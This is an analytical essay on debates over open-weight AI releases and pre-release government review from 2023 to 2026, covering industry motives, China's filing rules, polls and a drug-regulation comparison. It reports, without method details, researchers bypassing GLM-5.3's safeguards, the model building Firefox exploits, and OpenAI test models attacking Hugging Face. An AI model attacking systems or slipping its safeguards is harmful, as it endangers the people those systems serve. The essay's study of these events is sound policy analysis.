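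In 2023 Andreessen warned that China might come to dominate AI if America regulated it. By July 2026 Chinese companies already led in open-weight models. Some officials therefore wanted to keep the Chinese models out, while the signers wanted more American ones so that businesses would not have to depend on foreign technology. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that the signers never mentioned China directly. A company that has downloaded Kimi can keep running it whatever Moonshot or Beijing decides, so it depends on China mainly for the next version.

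Many signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, Dell sells servers and Microsoft rents out computing power. Google had given chips to the people copying GPT-2 for much the same reason. OpenAI's signature is especially hard to take as a statement of belief. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Three weeks after OpenAI signed, its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with advanced hacking capabilities.

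### Anthropic's reasons for not signing

Critics, including David Sacks, accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed models from competition. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build stronger models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. Whether the weights were public made no difference to this. His second fear was that people would use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models would not behave as their developers intended. He thought open weights could make this risk worse, but a ban on their use by American businesses would not help, because attackers were unlikely to be legitimate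 American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- It should act against large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release.

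He agreed with the signers that open weights widened access and gave customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily made safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helped defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against that weapon would take years.

Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt responded two days later in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He argued that Anthropic opposed a ban while asking for policies that would make good open models much harder to build. In his view, if tests can detect a dangerous model regardless of how it was made, punishing distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He found the complaint about distillation hard to accept from a company that had paid a large settlement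 for using pirated books. He added that compulsory testing could become box-checking that only the largest companies can afford, and he thought that vetting technologies in advance had generally worked badly and helped foreign competitors.

Masnick was right that a crackdown on distillation would benefit Anthropic. But Amodei had proposed it mainly to slow the Chinese state, which a safety test would not do. The law firm Mishcon de Reya identified the weakness in Amodei's reasoning more precisely than Masnick did, pointing out that wanting the right government to have the best models "is not a safety argument", though it may be good American policy.

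Whether testing would cost too much depends on which models must be tested. Amodei wanted to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Any company that can train a model like K3.1 Pro, which has three trillion weights, can probably pay for tests. Amodei himself raised the larger problem, which is that compulsory testing "would need to be global" and include China. He thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, since it would be in danger too. Without China's agreement, an American law could delay Ergo but not Kimi.

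Anthropic's critics could also cite its own response when the government restricted Fable 5 in June. The company had protested that other companies' models had the same capability. The Next Web pointed out that the July signatories were making much the same argument when they said that a restriction removes a capability only from people who obey it. The comparison is a fair objection to a ban, but Amodei was proposing tests for everyone's models, including Anthropic's.

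### Attack and defence

In 2019 and 2023, people argued about attackers and defenders with little evidence from real attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally for hacking ability had attacked the hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The incident supports the signers' claims that closed models can fail dangerously and that defenders can use open ones. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research group, thought Hugging Face's chief executive drew too much from it. He said that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their methods in a week.

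Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions. This was a staged release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019, but GLM-5.3 was far more capable and Z.ai, unlike OpenAI, set a date in advance.

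The delay did not produce strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. The Anthropic researchers acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could also help defenders. They argued that Anthropic was right to limit access to Mythos Preview in April, because this had given defenders time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before similar models spread.

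An experiment with Mozilla's Firefox browser shows how short such a head start can be. Mozilla publishes the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users, so an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six recent Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. In the attack they described, a user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

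This is stronger evidence of danger than anyone had about GPT-2 or LLaMA, although it comes from an experiment rather than an observed crime. It also weakens the analogy with open-source software that the July signatories, including Mozilla, relied on. Openness helps outsiders find and repair faults, but attackers can now use a published repair as a guide within the same few days. Mozilla can send out updates faster, but no comparable remedy exists for the biological attacks that Amodei feared.

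### Testing before the weights came out

Chinese developers often sold access to a new model before publishing its weights, which gave governments a chance to test it. AISI and the American testing centre CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before the weights were due. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of browser exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

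A licensing authority could have used these results to approve or refuse publication. AISI and CAISI had no such power over Moonshot, but they could tell defenders in advance what to expect. CAISI could not give advance warning about GLM-5.2 because it finished its assessment on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai had published the weights.

Moonshot left a similar interval for K3.1 Pro. It launched the model on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It released them on that date. Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models, The Rundown AI reported.

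It is unclear whether anyone outside the three companies tested these models before the weights were released. Amazon had no legal duty to submit Ergo to the American government. The EU's AI Act could require Mistral to test a sufficiently large model, but not to wait for approval. Moonshot had to follow China's filing rules, which gave American officials no say.

### Left out of the framework talks

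Smaller American developers could not easily find out what their own government wanted. When the White House showed companies its review framework in August, it generally left out smaller and open-source firms, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). On 9 September, more than two dozen groups, including the R Street Institute, which had opposed SB 1047, asked Trump to publish the framework. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could lead to regulatory capture (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They did not ask the government to abandon review.

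Stan (2026) made the complaint more bluntly in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The complaint is plausible for start-ups that plan to sell closed models, but the framework reportedly did not cover open-source models at first. If so, open-source developers could publish without waiting, and the review delayed the same large companies that had seen the rules.

Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer, and K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind in November, so the gap for the best open models had narrowed since August. But these measurements are weak evidence of how the secrecy affected American start-ups, because Moonshot is outside the American system and the leading American open model came from Amazon, one of the world's largest companies. If secret rules do discourage smaller American developers, Moonshot and Z.ai will benefit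 along with OpenAI and Google.

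## How much the norm explains

People who published models or opposed review often cited permissionless innovation, but most of them also had other reasons to act as they did. When Meta published Llama 2, for example, LeCun's beliefs and Zuckerberg's business plans both favoured release, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Cases in which the norm and the other reasons would have led to different decisions are better evidence of the norm's influence.

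| Possible main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Permissionless innovation | People resist review even when they gain nothing by it, and object to private gatekeepers as well as official ones |
| Commercial interest | Companies change position when their business changes, and competitors disagree according to who would gain |
| Scientific custom | Researchers publish whatever others need to check a result, including the training data |
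| Rivalry with China | Resistance grows as Chinese models improve, and the same people support restrictions that hurt China |
| Merits of the objections | People change their minds when a proposal or the evidence changes |

### Companies whose business changed

Commercial interest explains the release decisions of large companies better than anything else. OpenAI had no product to sell when it published the weights of its first language model, GPT-1 (*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2025). It kept GPT-3's weights private once it could charge for access. When LLaMA's weights leaked, Meta tried to remove them from the internet, but it published Llama 2's weights less than five months after the leak. It kept its best models private after it began selling access to them. Mistral defended open models while Europe was writing its AI Act, then launched its best model without publishing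 its weights.

The split over federal review in May 2026 also fits. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg joined David Sacks in lobbying Trump against it. Anthropic and OpenAI were already limiting access to their models with advanced hacking abilities, so a formal process would have added relatively little burden. Anthropic also had reason to want written rules because the White House had reportedly stopped it from offering Mythos to more companies, but had given less scrutiny to OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5, which was nearly as capable. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies were trying to catch up, and a 90-day review might have slowed them.

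Commercial interest does not explain every position. Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024, when his AI company was younger and the proposed rules were stricter. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos in April 2026, before any official told it to. Commercial interest also does not explain why companies argued from permissionless innovation, since they could have argued that delay is expensive. They talked about innovation and theoretical harms because many programmers, investors and officials already found such arguments persuasive. The norm therefore helped companies win support for positions they often held for other reasons.

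### Volunteers with nothing to sell

The best evidence that the norm itself influenced release decisions comes from people with no AI product to sell. Connor Leahy tried to copy GPT-2 as a student, EleutherAI's volunteers set out to replace GPT-3, and Georgi Gerganov made LLaMA run on a laptop. None of them had an income from AI to protect at the time. Leahy and EleutherAI also objected to OpenAI, a private company, controlling access to its models, so dislike of government alone can't explain their views.

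EleutherAI's members could not have trained large models alone. Google and CoreWeave supplied the chips, and both hoped to gain customers or expertise. The norm helps explain why people wanted to copy the models, but they were able to do so because companies had a commercial interest in helping. EleutherAI also said that it would hold back a model of unprecedented size, so even its members did not think that builders should release everything.

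Hobbyists who only use open models also benefit from their release, so they may oppose review both on principle and because they want the next free model. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members saw legal requirements such as SB 1047's "kill switch" as incompatible with open distribution, although the final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Some members insisted that a model was open source only if its developer also published the data and code. Others cared more about what they could do with the model, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with the weights.

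### What researchers thought they owed one another

If scientific custom were the main cause, developers would publish much more than weights, as the Swiss universities behind the Apertus models did. They released the weights and training code under a permissive licence, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that every training dataset is public. The universities also published a summary of the training data and a copyright policy for the European Union's rules, so openness and regulation did not conflict in their case. Meta, by contrast, published Llama 2 without its training data, so businesses can use the model but scientists cannot easily check it.

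Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers about publication. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. The survey ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2. Funding came from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the foundation Open Philanthropy and the Minerva Research Initiative, a US Defense Department programme.

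Of those asked, 84 per cent thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 per cent thought that they must always share the trained model. Most thought that researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, data and models. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly, which is surprising if commercial interest shaped their views. The norm of publishing was therefore much stronger for ideas than for model weights, which matter most for misuse.

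Zhang and colleagues also found that 59 per cent of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", meaning a serious discussion of the ethical implications before publication (20 per cent agreed strongly and 39 per cent somewhat). This did not require government approval, and the question did not specify who could stop a paper. The researchers surveyed had little trust in governments and armed forces, and much more in scientific associations. Someone with these views could support review by colleagues but oppose review by the National Security Agency.

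Later surveys of researchers are less helpful on release decisions. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from leading laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. All but one agreed that the laboratories should assess risks before deployment and have outsiders audit their models. The sample was small and hand-picked, and the questions were about what companies should do, not whether the law should require it. Markus Anderljung, who later that year led the proposal that considered licensing, worked on both surveys.

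*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey about AI that might have feelings or other experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2, 253 AI researchers averaged −0.09 on whether governments should regulate such systems now, and 372 members of the public averaged 0.81. But the researchers rejected the view that governments should never regulate them (−1.17), and they wanted developers to introduce safeguards now (0.79). Like Zhang's respondents, they preferred that developers take precautions themselves, but their answers may not apply to the release of ordinary models.

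### China as a reason

Rivalry with China cannot explain how resistance to review began. The Clinton White House published its framework in 1997, and the arguments over GPT-2 were mostly about propaganda and scientific openness. In the 2019 survey, researchers rated reducing the risks of US–China competition as the least important of 13 issues, at 1.77 out of 3, while the American public gave it 2.52. Zhang and colleagues thought the wording might have lowered the researchers' score.

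By 2023 Andreessen was warning of Chinese dominance, and in May 2026 the president gave America's lead over China as his reason for not signing the order on review. The argument became more persuasive as Chinese models improved, as one would expect if the rivalry was a real cause. But the rivalry also led people to support restrictions. Officials considered banning Chinese open models, and Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips. Someone who mainly wants to stay ahead of China has no reason to defend freely releasing American weights that Chinese companies can download.

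Voters seem to find the argument less convincing than officials do. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American technological leadership. In that survey, 79 per cent thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries, but 80 per cent wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9 per cent preferred speed. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll that found about the same division. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a Change Research survey of 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, found that they also preferred rules, even if the United States might lose its lead.

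### Whether the arguments changed anyone's mind

Some participants judged proposals on their merits. Anthropic at first refused to support SB 1047, but after legislators made many of the changes it wanted, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Jeremy Howard saw value in a pause over GPT-2 but opposed licensing in 2023 because he thought licensing, unlike a short delay, would concentrate power. The Trump administration revoked Biden's reporting rules, then began drafting its own testing scheme after Mythos showed what a model could do to software. Commercial interest does not easily explain that change, and permissionless innovation would have favoured waiting for an actual attack.

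Other opponents, including NetChoice, kept opposing SB 1047 after the amendments. Y Combinator's claim about prison was false when it was made. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would become de facto licensing, and the events of June 2026 partly confirmed this fear. But Kahn cites reports that Sacks had said earlier in the same week that he would not oppose the scheme, and the fear was just as reasonable then.

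Someone may therefore have made a good argument for reasons that had little to do with its merits. Likewise, Masnick's complaint that Anthropic would profit from a crackdown on distillation did not show that the crackdown was a bad idea. The merits of the arguments explain some changes of position among people who had studied a proposal closely, but they explain less of the organised campaigns, which often used the same arguments against quite different rules.

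### What the public wanted

Most polls show large majorities for testing AI before release, which suggests that resistance to review does not reflect public opinion, but several of the organisations behind these polls campaign for regulation. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), describes its work in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* as teaching people about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI". Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose poll appeared in The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), and the Institute for Family Studies, which reported its results in *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, both lobby for binding standards. The Future of Life Institute, which works on the danger that AI could pose to humanity's survival, also polled Republicans.

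Two pollsters had less of a stake. The survey company Verasight paid for its own poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which does not advocate policies, published *Common Ground 2026* (2026).

| Poll, 2026 | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, February | 2,509 adults | 78% for a government test before AI makes critical decisions |
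| Institute for Family Studies, May | 1,000 people | 82% for White House vetting, 4% against |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May | Republican voters | 71% for mandatory tests, 17% for voluntary ones, 12% for none |
| Future of Life Institute, May | Republican voters | 79% for government tests before release |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | 65% for required review, 22% for voluntary review |
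| Verasight, June | 1,690 adults | 89% for independent review, 80% for a federal power to block |

Support for federal oversight varied with the wording of the question, but a majority remained in favour. Across eight questions asked by the AI Policy Institute, support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security tests to 78 per cent when the only alternative was no regulation. Given a choice between a formal review like the one for new drugs and a light-touch approach, 68 per cent chose the review. Voters under 35 were less supportive, and only half of them preferred required review to voluntary review.

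The Maryland programme's earlier survey is the most useful for testing the norm, because respondents read arguments on both sides before giving their final answer. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 1,202 adults considered whether the government should test AI that makes decisions about matters such as loans and hiring. Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against testing convincing, including the claim that such caution would hurt innovation. Between 77 and 84 per cent found the arguments for testing convincing, and 79 per cent ultimately supported a government test before use. Most people therefore saw some merit in permissionless innovation but still wanted testing. The question did not cover the release of general-purpose models.

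Many of these opinions are probably shallow. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a model, 56 per cent said they did not know enough to answer. Most of the polls also used online panels that people choose to join. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center recruited 1,320 adults by random sampling, which is more reliable. It found that 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent too much, but it did not ask about review before release. In October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported similar worry about the pace of development.

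Like the researchers, the public did not particularly want officials to do the testing. In the Gallup survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48 per cent wanted the government to, and 37 per cent wanted each company to. But support for releasing models with no review at all is hard to find. Resistance to review came from a fairly small group of developers, investors and officials, who cared about the question more than most voters did and had more money to spend on it.

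### Medicines

Drug companies also want profits, have foreign competitors and employ scientists who publish, but they accept that a regulator must approve a medicine before they sell it. Commercial interest alone therefore does not make an industry reject prior approval.

*Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025) explains the difference between drug regulation and digital technology law partly by the mistakes each tries to avoid. Drug regulators mainly want to keep harmful products off the market, and accept that they will sometimes delay or lose a good one. Digital technology law lets companies sell products before they are reviewed, because lawmakers feared losing good products more than admitting bad ones. To get approval, a drug company must show that its product is safe, that it works and that the company can make it to a consistent quality. This takes years of trials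 and can cost billions of dollars.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that such delays cause deaths, an argument that Thierer and Andreessen later applied to AI. Larouche and Yu reply that someone always bears the burden of finding out whether a product is harmful. Under prior approval the company bears it before the sale, whereas under the digital approach users may bear it afterwards by being hurt. They add that approval can encourage innovation by giving buyers a reason to trust a new product. But they accept that it steers companies towards improvements that fit the existing tests and away from products that do not, such as treatments tailored to one patient.

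They also argue that the law shapes companies' "innovation culture". Drug developers learn to think about harm early, while technology companies learned to "move fast and break things", in Facebook's old motto. On this account, permissionless innovation is partly a habit that software companies acquired because nobody required them to get approval. If so, AI companies might get used to review as drug companies did, and their present resistance is weak evidence of whether they could work under it.

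The comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm, because medicines differ from AI models in other ways. A drug treats a particular disease, so a trial can measure whether patients recover. A general-purpose model has no defined list of uses to test. Established drug companies may also have a commercial reason to accept an approval system, since it keeps out cheaper competitors. Even good trials leave room for disagreement. The American regulator approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, while the European and Japanese regulators turned it down.

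The United States adopted prior approval of medicines in response to proven harm. Congress first required evidence of safety before sale in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, it also required proof that a drug works. A country that waits for harm before making rules may therefore still end up requiring approval in advance.

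### China's filing rules

China requires approval before a company offers a chatbot to the public, and Chinese companies still make the leading open-weight models. This is the most obvious counterexample to the claim that prior approval stops innovation, but the rules cover only part of what those companies do.

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, which took effect that August. The measures cover services that produce text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. If such a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the regulator. In practice this includes almost any general chatbot. Officials test the model and can hold up the application, so filing works as prior approval. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie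 Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after getting clearance. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

A technical standard from early 2024 lists 31 risks that the assessment is meant to address, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should. The standard sets an evaluation gate with published pass marks, which the American framework of August 2026 lacked. But it mostly covers what a chatbot will say, with much less on whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

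The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, though an earlier draft had covered research and development as well. The measures do not require approval to train a model, use it inside a company or sell it only abroad. They do not specify whether uploading weights counts as providing a service. A company that publishes weights on a foreign website can plausibly argue that it is not providing one, but it must still file if it runs a public chatbot in China.

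Chinese companies thus lead in releasing open weights, which the approval rules barely address. DeepSeek relaxed its terms while the rules were in force. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) notes that the company published V3 under a licence that restricted harmful uses, then released its next well-known model, R1, under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions.

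China's case disproves the strongest version of the argument against review, that a country that requires approval for public AI services cannot produce excellent models. But Chinese models might have been better, or reached users sooner, without the filing rules. American chip export limits held the companies back, while state support, skilled engineers and a home market without ChatGPT helped them. Nobody can separate these effects from those of the rules by looking at one country.

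China's record also weakens the claim that open release depends on the American norm. Moonshot and Z.ai publish weights in a country whose government plainly favors requiring approval before release. They have commercial reasons to do so, since foreign customers who would not send data to a Chinese server may still download a model. Their engineers may also share the habits of open-source programmers elsewhere, evidently without their government sharing them.

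### What the evidence cannot settle

The record contains perhaps a dozen important releases and about as many serious proposals for review, and the same few companies and people appear in many of them. Several causes also changed at once between 2023 and 2026, as models became more dangerous, Chinese competitors improved and American companies began to earn far more from AI. An outsider can usually find at least two explanations that fit a company's change of position in those years.

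Public statements, such as OpenAI's signature on the 2026 letter for open weights, do not always reveal a company's reasons. People are more candid in interviews like Shevlane's, but they may remember their motives as better than they were, and he spoke to few of the executives who made the largest commercial decisions.

The most serious gap is that nobody has a list of the models that developers decided not to release. Meta disclosed that it held back one version of Llama 2, but other companies may have dropped models quietly because a test alarmed them, a lawyer advised against release or the product was not good enough. If many did so for safety reasons, the published record overstates developers' commitment to free release. The record also understates the burden of review if fear of regulation stopped many harmless models.
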